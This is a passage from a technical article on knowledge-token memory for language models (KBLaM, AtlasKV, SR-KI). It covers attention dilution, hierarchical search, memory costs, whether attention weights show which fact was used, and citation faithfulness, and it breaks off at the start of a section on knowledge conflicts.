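The remaining approach changes how attention compares a query with a key. Many language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between the tokens. A store of facts has no natural order, and Godavarti asks what should replace position. The paper compares three scores for entry $j$:

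- A plain dot product, $q^{\top}k_j$.
- A dot product with an operator tied to the entry's identifier, $q^{\top}R_j k_j$. The operator is a matrix that transforms the key, for example by rotating it.
- A dot product with an operator computed from the entry's content, $q^{\top}\varphi_\theta(c_j)k_j$, where one network $\varphi_\theta$ serves every entry.

If the identifier is a storage location, the order of the facts affects the scores. Take the query (1, 0) and the key (1, 0), and suppose that the first location's operator leaves keys unchanged while the second's rotates them by 90 degrees. The fact scores 1 in the first location and 0 in the second. Godavarti proves that scores depend on order whenever the operators treat at least one stored key differently in different locations. Every score is independent of order only if all locations have the same effect on the keys, in which case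 the identifier doesn't affect the scores.

A store could instead learn an operator for each fact and keep the two together when the fact moves. Order then no longer matters, but the model gains freedom with every fact. Godavarti measures this by *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well a family of models can fit random labels, with 1 as the maximum here. For $M$ facts and $n$ training examples spread evenly over them, with at least as many examples as facts, the proof gives a lower bound of

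$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{M/n}$$

With a million examples, that is 0.05 for 10,000 facts and 0.5 for a million facts. Each fact's operator can adapt to the random labels of its own examples, which is easier when there are fewer examples per fact. The bound suggests a risk of overfitting but doesn't prove that a trained model will overfit. A more practical objection is that every new fact would need training before the model could use it.

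Computing operators from content avoids both problems. Order can't affect the scores, and the bound on complexity depends on the size of the shared network, not on the number of facts. The proof assumes that the network's weights are bounded, that small changes in them have limited effects, and that no fact has trainable weights of its own. The bound grows with the square root of the number of shared weights, so it guarantees an advantage over separate operators only when facts greatly outnumber those weights. For example, a network with a million weights has no proven advantage on a store of 10,000 facts.

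The theorems also do not show that content-computed operators are better than a plain dot product. KBLaM computes its ordinary keys from content through shared adapters, so they too are independent of order and add no weights per fact. Godavarti shows that a system can apply each operator to its key in advance and store the result. Attention then computes a plain dot product with the transformed key, so a sufficiently flexible key encoder could produce the same scores.

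The operators can also be multiplied, which is more relevant to following links. If "father" corresponds to a rotation by 40 degrees, "grandfather" can be a rotation by 80, so one comparison can cover two links. A model won't necessarily learn such angles, though.

Godavarti trained small transformers on text and triples together, once per setting, but did not test the theorems about stored facts. On synthetic data, also applying the operators to the values raised the share of graph questions with the right answer in the top five from 17% to 78%. On real data, the best model of this kind ranked the right answer first for only 9.1% of the triples it had been trained on. A model given the triples as text got nothing right in the real-data tests, but it beat the version with special operators, 98% to 90%, in one synthetic test of carrying facts from the graph over to text.

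The experiments included facts that combine two links, such as who is whose grandfather. But the training data contained those facts, either as triples or as text, so the results can't show whether the models had learned to combine two links.

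## How many facts can attention search before it picks the wrong one?

However facts are stored, attention must first find the right one, which gets harder as the store grows. A wrong fact may score higher than the right one. The right fact may also score highest but still have little influence, because thousands of low-scoring facts together receive most of the attention weight. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes both failures in long prompts, and the same arithmetic applies to stored facts.

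### How distractors dilute attention

Suppose the right fact scores $\Delta$ points higher than each of the other $M-1$ facts, and that these distractors all have the same score. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so the distractors' scores can be set to 0. Each distractor then contributes $e^0=1$ to the sum, and the weight of the right fact is

$$w=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+M-1}$$

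With $\Delta=5$, the right fact gets as much attention weight as 148 distractors combined. It therefore receives about 60% of the total weight in a store of 100 facts, but only about 1.5% in a store of 10,000.

| Facts in the store | Weight of the right fact if Δ = 5 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000015 | 21.1 |

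Each tenfold increase in the number of stored facts requires a lead about 2.3 points larger. Real distractors don't all have the same score, but a lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that, among $M$ facts, a lead of $\ln((M-1)/\delta)$ over the best distractor always gives the right fact a weight of at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 facts, a lead of 11.5 points guarantees a weight of at least 0.9.

Ranking first is much easier for the right fact than getting most of the attention weight. Suppose the distractors' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the right fact scores 5 points above their average. Among 10,000 facts, it ranks first about 99.7% of the time but gets less than 1% of the weight. With a billion facts, nearly 300 distractors would outscore it.

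A model can multiply all its scores by a larger number, which widens the gaps between them. This helps when the right fact ranks first, but otherwise it gives more weight to the top-scoring distractor. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, calculates that for random distractors with long key vectors, the right fact must score at least $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ above the average, even with the best possible multiplier. Here $M$ is the number of facts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores. For $\sigma=1$, the required margin is 4.3 points for 10,000 facts and 6.4 for a billion.

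Some distractors also matter far more than others. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) estimates that a passage resembling the right one can draw as much attention as 340 unrelated passages. If a tenth of the distractors resemble the right passage, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. In a knowledge base, similar distractors would be other facts about the same entity, or the same property of an entity with a similar name. Tests that choose distractors at random include few of these, so 10,000 random facts may be easier to search than 500 facts about one company.

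Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights, on 256 documents at a time, to name the right document from a collection stored as keys and values. With 500 documents, the right one supplied 91% of the output of a late attention layer, measured by vector length. That share fell to 19% with 2,500 documents and 1% with 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers still received a fairly strong signal, but it came almost entirely from the wrong documents. The model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

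Some attention heads could still find the right document after the weights had become diluted. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, while the model named it for only 19%. At 10,000 documents, even the best-ranking heads usually failed to find it.

The most successful changes either widened the leads or removed distractors. Multiplying the scores by $s\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is a constant, gives the right document a weight of roughly $1/(1+N^{1-s\Delta})$. The weight stays high as the collection grows if $s\Delta > 1$. This scaling raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Keeping only the 256 best documents partway through the model raised it to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of an ordinary vector search trained on the same data. Adding a learned constant to the softmax's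 denominator hardly helped. Memory Sparse Attention, which also selects documents inside the model, fell from 93.8% to 16.0% in the same test.

### What KBLaM's correction does

In KBLaM's shared softmax, a growing store takes weight from the prompt as well as from the right fact. For stores larger than the 100 triples used in training, Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the score of every fact when the model answers a question:

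$$\tilde{w}_{n,m}=\log C-\log M+\frac{\tilde q_n\cdot\tilde k_m}{\sqrt D},\qquad C=100$$

This multiplies each fact's exponential by $C/M$, which is 1/100 for a store of 10,000 facts. In the earlier example with $\Delta=5$, suppose the exponentials of the prompt tokens add up to 250.

| Share of attention weight | 100 facts | 10,000 facts, no correction | 10,000 facts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
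| Prompt | 50% | 2% | 71% |
| Right fact | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Other facts | 20% | 96% | 28% |

The correction keeps the facts from taking too much attention from the prompt, as intended. But it shifts every fact's score by the same amount, so it doesn't raise the right fact's weight relative to the others. The right fact gets about 1.5% of the facts' combined weight with or without the correction, and the correction lowers its share of the total weight across the facts and the prompt.

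Shifting some scores more than others could help if the store contains many near-duplicates. For each group of similar entries, Park subtracts the logarithm of the group's size from each member's score. This removes the advantage a large group gets from its size, but the group's highest-scoring member can still outscore the right fact. Averaging the scores within each group before the softmax removes most of that risk when the right fact is in a group of its own. In a test with real sentences, however, averaging could discard useful evidence when several members of a group were relevant.

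KBLaM's correction doesn't change the order of the facts either. Wang and colleagues evaluated its search by that order, using the attention weights in the 15th layer. On their synthetic data, KBLaM usually ranked the right triple first, though slightly less often than BM25, a standard keyword search, and the two were nearly equal at ranking it in the top five. Both did worse on the Enron data, and KBLaM fell further behind as the store grew. When GPT-4 had reworded the names in the questions, for example by turning "Euler's Edifice" into "Euler's Building", KBLaM did better than BM25 at every size. Wang and colleagues conclude that KBLaM can grow to 10,000 triples with little loss of performance, but later teams that rebuilt it got much worse results at that size.

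### How much memory does a fact need?

A knowledge token has a key and a value in every layer that reads it. For Llama 3 8B with two bytes per number, each fact takes

$$32\ \text{layers}\times 2\times 4{,}096\ \text{numbers}\times 2\ \text{bytes}=524{,}288\ \text{bytes}$$

or about half a megabyte. Ten thousand facts need 5.2 GB in addition to about 16 GB for the model's weights, which fits easily on the 80 GB processor that Wang and colleagues used. A hundred thousand facts need 52 GB. If only every third layer reads the facts, each takes 0.18 MB and 100,000 take 18 GB.

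These figures roughly match the measurements. Huang and colleagues report that KBLaM needs more than 40 GB for 100,000 triples. If they supplied facts to every third layer, as they do in their own system, the facts and the model would take up 34 GB, and working memory would plausibly take up the rest. Yu and colleagues measured more than 30 GB for 30,000 entries in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. The calculated total is about 27 GB, with 12 GB for the entries and about 15 GB for the model.

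Storing the keys and values of a billion facts for every third layer would take 180 terabytes. A store with that many facts therefore has to keep them in a more compact form, and the model has to find the few relevant ones without scoring them all.

### AtlasKV

Huang and colleagues designed AtlasKV to do this by turning the triples of a knowledge graph directly into training data. The system hides a triple's subject or object, and a language model rewrites the relation as a noun. For example, in a triple that gives a reason John founded StockLemon.com, the relation "because" becomes "cause". The key is then "the cause of John founded StockLemon.com", the value is the hidden reason, and adding "What is" to the key gives a question.

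Many entries in these graphs are events like this one rather than named entities, and attention retrieved triples more accurately when the training data included both. With both, it ranked the right triple first for 47.3% of questions when searching 10,000 triples from a graph of scientific papers. This dropped to 9.1% when the training data contained only named entities and to 3.6% when it contained only events.

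AtlasKV arranges the keys in three levels so that it can search a large store. With the default settings, it searches a billion triples as follows.

1. Before any questions arrive, a clustering program sorts the keys into a million groups of about a thousand, then sorts those into a thousand larger groups. Each group gets a key that summarizes the keys inside it.

2. The model compares its query with the 1,000 keys at the top level and keeps the best 128.

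3. Those 128 groups contain 128,000 smaller groups. The model scores all of their keys and keeps 64.

4. Those 64 groups contain 64,000 facts. The model scores these and keeps 16, whose values enter the attention formula.

The search compares the query with 193,000 keys instead of a billion. For a large store of $M$ facts, the number of comparisons is about $193\sqrt[3]{M}$, so storing a thousand times as many facts makes the search only ten times as long.

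Huang and colleagues report that a billion triples need less than 20 GB of GPU memory. This is plausible, since the largest batch of keys in the search, the 128,000 in the third step, takes about 1 GB per layer. The rest of the store has to sit in ordinary memory or on disk, because even the sentence encoder's original vectors would take about 1.5 terabytes, at 384 numbers each for the smaller encoder they used.

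Their main accuracy table stops at 10,000 triples. It gives the percentage of questions for which the right triple ranked first:

| Test data | System | 100 triples | 1,000 triples | 10,000 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | KBLaM | 50.9 | 25.5 | 7.3 |
| | AtlasKV, pruned | 67.3 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| | AtlasKV, all keys scored | 76.4 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| Scientific papers | KBLaM | 25.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
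| | AtlasKV, pruned | 87.3 | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| | AtlasKV, all keys scored | 92.7 | 72.7 | 47.3 |
| Web pages | KBLaM | 23.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| | AtlasKV, pruned | 89.1 | 61.8 | 40.0 |
| | AtlasKV, all keys scored | 96.4 | 83.6 | 61.8 |

The KBLaM figures are for 20,000 training steps. After 3,000 steps, KBLaM scored 9.1% on the largest Enron store.

These tests were small. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but the scores at 100 triples or more are multiples of 1/55, which suggests 55 questions per test. If so, the difference between 7.3% and 9.1% is one question, and a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The large gaps between KBLaM and AtlasKV are still too big to be chance.

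The rerun also puts KBLaM at a disadvantage by using a sentence encoder with 384 numbers per vector, whereas the original KBLaM used one with 1,536. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 3,072-number encoder. KBLaM then ranked the right triple first for 20.7% of questions on the largest Enron store, slightly ahead of pruned AtlasKV at 19.0%. AtlasKV reached 36.2% when it scored all keys. On the other two datasets, KBLaM remained at 10.5% or lower. So the encoder explains much of KBLaM's poor results on Enron, but varied training data still made a large difference.

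On the scientific papers, pruning cut accuracy at 10,000 triples from 47.3% to 16.4%. It also slowed answers at the sizes timed, because the system has to move keys between ordinary memory and the GPU. At 10,000 triples, an answer took 6.2 seconds on average with pruning and 2.1 seconds without it.

Accuracy at a billion triples could be much worse, because the experiments barely tested the first stage of pruning. By the paper's formula, a store of 10,000 triples has 22 groups at the top level, and the default setting keeps up to 128, so it discards none. The top level doesn't exceed 128 groups until the store has about two million triples. Accuracy can fall sharply when this stage does discard groups. In another experiment, which used 10,000 triples from web pages, lowering the limit from 64 groups to 32 reduced top-five accuracy at the middle level from 50.0% to 9.6%. The top level there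 must have had more groups than the formula gives, or a limit of 32 would have made no difference. Huang and colleagues also tried different settings on 100,000 triples, but they report no accuracy for a million or a billion.

A larger store can still be worth having when the search is unreliable. GPT-4o graded AtlasKV's answers to questions about web pages. They scored an average of 46 out of 100 when AtlasKV had a store of 10,000 triples that contained the answers, and 11 when it had a store of 100 triples that didn't.

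*Product keys* allow a faster search that is still exact. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) builds a million keys by pairing each of 1,024 half-length keys with each of another 1,024. A dot product with a full key is the sum of the dot products with its halves. The search can therefore split the query in two, find the best k halves in each list and compare only the k² combinations, which are certain to include the best k keys. But the model learns these half-keys in training, and they form a complete grid in which every pairing is a key. Keys computed from the text of facts don't form such a grid, so this method can't search an existing knowledge base directly. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) uses product keys partly because an ordinary search index has to be rebuilt as the keys change during training. KBLaM's keys stay fixed once the adapters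 are trained, so an ordinary index suits it better.

### SR-KI

AtlasKV learns to search from correct answers alone. In SR-KI, Yu and colleagues also train attention on which entries are right. They begin by training adapters as in KBLaM, with up to 100 entries. To find the layer that most needs the facts, they then give the right entries to one layer at a time and random wrong ones to the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers were best when the 25th layer received the right entries, whichever of three sentence encoders was used. They call this layer the *retrieval layer* and train it further on stores of 1,000 entries.

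For each question, they average every entry's attention score in this layer over the tokens of the prompt. They then compare each right entry with the wrong entries that scored highest:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\frac{e^{a_j/T}}{e^{a_j/T}+\sum_{i\in W}e^{a_i/T}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the average score of right entry $j$, $J$ is the number of right entries, and $W$ is the set of high-scoring wrong ones. Dividing by $T=0.05$ magnifies small differences in score. If a right entry scores 0.1 higher than a wrong one, it counts for 7.4 times as much in this formula, compared with 1.1 times without the division. Training adds this loss to the usual one for predicting the answer.

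When the model answers a question, each layer before the retrieval layer keeps its own 100 best entries. The retrieval layer selects 100, and the few layers after it reuse those. With 40,000 entries in the store, each selection leaves out 99.75% of them. Without the shared selection, the BERTScore of the answers at this size fell from 0.60 to 0.36.

The layers before the 25th don't seem to need the right facts. Yu and colleagues gave these layers random wrong entries, and with 10,000 entries in the store, answers and recall stayed about the same. This fits the idea that early knowledge tokens act as a soft prompt.

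Each triple's source identifier is a separate entry, so a question about one fact requires two entries, and a question about two facts requires four. The table gives *recall*, the percentage of required entries that the search found, with 40,000 entries in the store. Those 40,000 probably include both triples and identifiers, since the test data has only 21,253 triples.

| Search | One fact | Two facts about one entity | One fact about each of two entities |
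|---|---|---|---|
| SR-KI, top 100 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| SR-KI, top 10 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 70.5 |
| SR-KI, top 2 or 4 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| Vector search, top 2 or 4 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 40.0 |

The last two rows count only the top two entries for questions about one fact and the top four for the others. By this strict measure, SR-KI's recall was at least 95.5% for every kind of question with 100 entries in the store. As the store grows, recall falls most for questions about two entities, probably because the averaged scores have to be high for two unrelated subjects at once. Average recall in the top ten also fell, from 88.9% to 78.0%, when the questions used aliases for names and relations.

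The vector search used the same sentence encoder as SR-KI and ranked entries by their similarity to the whole question. It was a fairly weak baseline because the encoder had no training on these questions, while SR-KI had trained on 150,000 similar ones. Splitting each question about two entities into two searches would probably also have improved the vector search's results. The results show that trained attention can compete with vector search at this size, but not that searching inside the model is inherently better.

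### Does attention learn to search without labels?

KBLaM and AtlasKV show that attention can learn to search without being told which entry is right. Huang and colleagues trained AtlasKV both on correct key-value pairs and on keys and values paired at random. At first, its errors in predicting answers were almost the same in both cases. After a certain point, they fell quickly with correct pairs but only slowly with random ones, which suggests that the model had begun to use the keys to find the values.

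The results of Yu and colleagues look much worse for unlabeled training. In their version of KBLaM, recall by the strict measure was 22% with 100 entries, 5% with 1,000 and 0.5% with 10,000. But they measured this at the 25th layer, which may not be where KBLaM searches. With 100 entries, the same model gave the right source identifier 97% of the time, which would be hard to do if it found only 22% of the entries it needed. The best layer also depends on how you look for it. In Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues found accurate rankings in the 15th layer, while the test that Yu and colleagues used picked the 30th.

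However, KBLaM's answers did collapse with larger stores. At 10,000 entries, nearly all of the answers received the same very low BERTScore, as if the model had produced nothing meaningful. One would expect this if the facts had drawn most of the attention away from the prompt. The attention formula that Yu and colleagues give for KBLaM doesn't include the correction for the size of the store, so they may have tested the model without it.

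Training on small stores may be a bigger problem than the lack of labels. With 100 facts, a 7-point lead in score gives the right one 92% of the attention weight, so training does little to widen the lead. With 10,000 facts, the same lead gives it only 10%. SR-KI's extra training used 1,000 entries and singled out the highest-scoring wrong ones, both of which push the model toward larger leads. SR-KI introduced the larger stores and the labels marking the right entries at the same time, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

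## Does a high attention weight show that the model used the fact?

Anyone can see which stored fact received the most attention weight, but the model may not have used that fact. The weight only measures how well a query matched a key, and a good match may have no effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues nonetheless write that KBLaM's use of its knowledge tokens "can be directly inspected through the attention score", and they treat the top-ranked triples as the evidence for an answer.

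The evidence for the claim includes heat maps made with a store of ten triples. Each map shows how much weight the words of a question put on each triple, and the weights match the entities in the question well. The maps cover only the 15th of Llama 3's 32 layers, average that layer's 32 heads, and leave out the weight on the question's own tokens. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that the other layers don't rank the triples as accurately, although closer study might reveal subtler patterns there.

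The accuracy tests at the same layer show whether attention found the triple the question was about, but not whether the answer came from it. A more informative test would take the questions where attention ranked a wrong triple first and check whether the model answered with that triple's value.

### What a weight leaves out

The softmax computes the weights in a layer from queries and keys alone. If someone blanked out a fact's value, the weights in that layer would stay exactly the same. To see what fact $m$ contributes, compare the layer's output $y$ with $y_{-m}$, the output it would produce without that fact:

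$$y-y_{-m}=w_m\,(v_m-y_{-m})$$

The fact's effect is its weight $w_m$ times the difference between its value $v_m$ and the average of everything else. If a fact has a weight of 0.8, but its value raises the answer's score only 0.5 points more than that average would, its effect is 0.4. A fact with a weight of 0.1 and a difference of 10 has a larger effect, 1.0, despite having an eighth of the weight. In KBLaM's early layers, values hardly vary between triples, so even perfect attention to the right triple would add almost the same vector as attention to a wrong one.

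Averaging attention weights over heads can also hide the important lookup. If one head of 32 puts a weight of 0.96 on the right fact and the others put none on it, the average is 0.03. An irrelevant fact that gets 0.05 from each of the other 31 heads averages almost 0.05, so it ranks higher on the averaged map.

Other layers may matter more than the one shown in the attention map, since they can cancel what it added or retrieve the fact again. Other layers probably did retrieve facts in the version of KBLaM that Yu and colleagues built, since it named the right source far more often than its 25th layer retrieved the required entries.

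### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers debated this question in 2019, mostly for small text classifiers with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.

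Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that weights altered separately for each example, after training, are not weights that a model would learn, and argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. In their own tests, they compared learned attention weights with equal weights on every word, measured how much the learned weights varied between training runs, and trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. On some datasets, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

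Both sides judged attention by altering something and measuring the effect on predictions, though they disagreed about which alterations were fair. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses such measurements to learn how to combine the attention weights of separate heads so that they predict how much an output would change if a source were removed. Its method performs about as well as methods that need far more computation. This suggests that attention weights do contain information about which sources the model used, but that learning which heads matter requires measuring the effects of actually removing sources.

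### Masking the heads that retrieve

Researchers can test whether a model relies on particular attention heads by masking them, which removes their contribution. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked *retrieval heads*, the few heads that pick out evidence from far back in a text. To find them in Llama 3.1 8B, they used 80 questions about texts of 16,000 tokens. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they measured how much weight the words of the question put on the tokens of the answer, then kept the 16 heads with the highest averages.

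The evidence so far was only a correlation. They then masked these heads while the model answered questions about texts of 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they also masked random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Heads masked | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| 16 random heads (median of 23 sets) | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| 16 retrieval heads | 54.4 | 44.1 |
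| 64 random heads (median of 10 sets) | 48.2 | – |
| 64 top-ranked retrieval heads | 7.1 | – |

Attention weights therefore identified heads that the model relies on. But Llama kept about two-thirds of its score without its 16 retrieval heads, so other heads can do much of what these heads do. Masking a head also removes everything it does for every question, so the experiment shows that the model relies on these heads in general, not that a given answer depended on a given passage.

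The heads mainly match words. In Llama, they tend to attend to the token just after an earlier occurrence of a word from the question. On average, they place 9.0% of a matching word's attention there, while other heads place 0.4%. They would probably also attend to a passage that repeats the question's wording without answering it.

Ma and colleagues used the heads to build a memory called HeadMem. It stores only their compressed keys, which take 448 bytes per token instead of about 131,000 for the full KV cache. For each question, the heads select 2,048 tokens, and the model reads those again as text. On texts of 128,000 tokens, HeadMem scored 72.1, compared with 69.4 for the full cache and 66.0 for BM25 keyword search, also limited to 2,048 tokens.

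This worked only because they had chosen the heads carefully. When they used attention from all the heads, the search found far fewer answers than BM25. The average in KBLaM's maps may be more reliable, because Wang and colleagues trained KBLaM's queries and keys to search for facts. Still, a separate map for each head would be more informative.

### Copying a state from one run to another

Besides masking, which removes something from a model, researchers can run the model on two prompts, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) used both methods on the same lookup in *Who Asks, Who Answers* and got results that seem at first to conflict.

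Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. Most of the model's layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, and only every fourth layer uses ordinary attention. One of the ordinary attention layers put a weight of 0.83 on the right pair. When the researchers set the outputs of the three compressing layers just before it to zero, that weight fell to 0.06, but the model still answered all 100 questions correctly because later attention layers found the value. Anyone who looked only at that one attention layer would have concluded that the model had not used the dictionary entry.

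The removal did halve the model's preference for the right value over an alternative. Zeng and colleagues then restored the three layers and copied in their output from a prompt with the same dictionary but a different question. The model answered the other question in 99% of cases. These layers therefore determined which pair the model looked up, even though it could still answer correctly without them. Deleting a fact can similarly fail to reveal that the model was using it, because the answer stays the same if the model can reach it another way.

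Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, copied states between runs to find out how models pick the right entry from a list. In a simple version of their test, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and must say what Tim loves. The other prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the state of the last token from this second prompt into the first run, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer reveals what the copied state contained:

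| New answer | What the state pointed to | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| jam | The second entry in the list | Positional |
| ale | The entry that contains Ann | Lexical |
| pie | The word "pie" itself | Reflexive |

The last of these could mean that the copied state already contained the finished answer. To check, they changed Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which doesn't appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at this layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the state held only a pointer to the answer.

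The study found a mixture of all three mechanisms across nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. In a list of 20 entries, position almost entirely determined behavior at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of it in the middle, where the other two mechanisms had more influence. A formula combining all three matched the probabilities that one model gave to the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every entry as equally likely.

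A high weight on the right entry could come from the entry's place in the list rather than its content. This is less of a concern for KBLaM's knowledge tokens, because the attention ignores their order and retrieving a fact depends on its key.

### Copying from the context or recalling from the weights

Even when attention finds the right fact, the model may still answer from its weights. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) looked for an internal difference between copying an answer from the context and recalling one from the weights. They wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same false answer. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but one sentence placed it in the Americas, while the other mentioned the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. A model tends to copy the answer from the first kind of sentence and ignore the second kind.

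They averaged the model's internal vectors at the tokens of the false answer for each kind of sentence and took the difference:

$$v=\mu_{\text{irrelevant}}-\mu_{\text{relevant}}$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the model's state should push it toward recall, and a negative multiple toward copying. Both worked to some extent in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. After a confident false statement, the model almost never gave the true answer, but adding $30v$ in an early layer made it do so up to 66% of the time. After a vague mention of the false answer, subtracting $3v$ in a middle layer made the model copy that answer up to 34% of the time.

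Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a tenth of the push needed to restore recall, worked at the subject, the false answer or the end of the prompt, and hardly affected fluency. Restoring recall worked only at the false answer's own tokens and made the text less fluent. Recall had the higher success rate, so "easier" refers only to the size and place of the push. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the tests used different kinds of sentences.

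When the push restored recall, attention in later layers shifted from the false answer to the subject of the question, and the true answer then became more probable than the false one. This is fairly good evidence that attention to a supplied answer is part of how a model copies it. But the evidence comes from models with only one or two billion weights, which were instructed to copy the answer from the context if it was there. The effects were also much weaker in the smallest model.

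### When a model names its source

In SR-KI, the model gives a letter identifying its source with each answer, so users don't have to interpret attention weights. For Darwin's birthplace, the store would hold one entry with the fact and another whose key is "The ID of the knowledge 'the birthplace of Darwin is United Kingdom'" and whose value is, say, Q. The letters change during training, so the model can't memorize them.

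SR-KI gave the right letter 98% of the time with 100 entries in the store and 69% of the time with 40,000. Random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time, so the model was clearly using the identifier entries. But the fact and its identifier are separate entries. The model could produce Darwin's birthplace from its weights and then use the question and its own answer to find the identifier, whose key contains both. The letter would then be right even if the stored fact had no influence on the answer. This could well happen, because the facts come from Wikidata and the model probably learned some of them in training.

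The test results also show that a model can answer correctly but give the wrong letters. When Yu and colleagues put the facts in an ordinary model's prompt and asked for two facts about one entity, the answers were almost perfect, with a BERTScore of 0.99, but only 43% of the letters were right. Changing a fact while keeping its identifier would show whether the answer depends on the fact, but they never do this in their main experiments.

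Citations to passages of text raise the same problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" and then add a correct but unfaithful citation to a document that supports the answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of this separation inside Llama 3.1 8B. They copied internal states between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same entity appeared in both the document and the question. The model's state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

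Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can be changed. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

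The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of the cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe these citations as unfaithful. The test shows that matching words can attract a citation and that a citation can change while the answer stays the same, but it doesn't show which passage the model used for its original answer.

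Their controls matter for any test of this kind. In another version, they added the words to passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time, but the added words had not attracted the citations, because the model had cited all of the passages before they added the words.

### An experiment on one knowledge token

The most direct test removes stored facts one at a time. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) does this in a model that has a memory but no attention, and measures how much the score of the chosen output falls after each removal. The fact whose removal causes the largest drop counts as the source. When the model's output was correct, this method identified the right fact every time.

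KBLaM would allow the same test, since users can delete any single triple. But deletion also shifts attention weight to other entries and may make the model refuse to answer, because it was trained to refuse when a fact is missing. Replacing the value is a cleaner test because it leaves the key unchanged.

1. Store invented facts whose values nobody could guess from the names, and keep only questions that the model can't answer without them.

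2. Ask each question and record the answer. Then replace the value of the relevant fact with another of the same kind and length, and ask again. ReefPulse Jellyfish might now aim to teach chess instead of improving home safety.

3. Restore the original value. Put the new value into a distractor instead, choosing one that also received a high attention weight, and ask once more.

4. Count how often the model gives the new value in each case, and subtract the rate for distractors from the rate for relevant facts.

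If the answer followed the relevant fact 90% of the time and the distractor 2% of the time, the 88-point difference would be strong evidence that the model uses the relevant fact. KBLaM closely copies invented descriptions, which already suggests that it does. These copies are better evidence than the heat maps, at least where the name gives no clue to the description.

A variant could test the maps themselves by inserting the new value only in the 15th layer and keeping the old one in all the others. If the model still gave the old answer, that layer would be good at finding facts but not the main route by which they reach the answer. Researchers could also check, over many questions, whether replacing the values of facts with higher weights in this layer changes the output more. If it does, the weights would be a quick way to estimate which facts the model used.

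## What happens when a stored fact contradicts what the model learned in training?

Even when attention retrieves a stored fact correctly, the model may still give a different answer that it learned in training. KBLaM's synthetic data hardly tests this, because the products it describes don't exist and the model learned no conflicting descriptions of them. The problem matters when a stored fact is meant to correct something the model learned, such as an outdated drug interaction.

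*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) defined a *knowledge conflict* as a contradiction between supplied information and what the model learned in training. The term now also covers contradictions between supplied texts and, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), inconsistencies within a model's own knowledge, which show up when the model answers a reworded question differently.

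### Earlier findings

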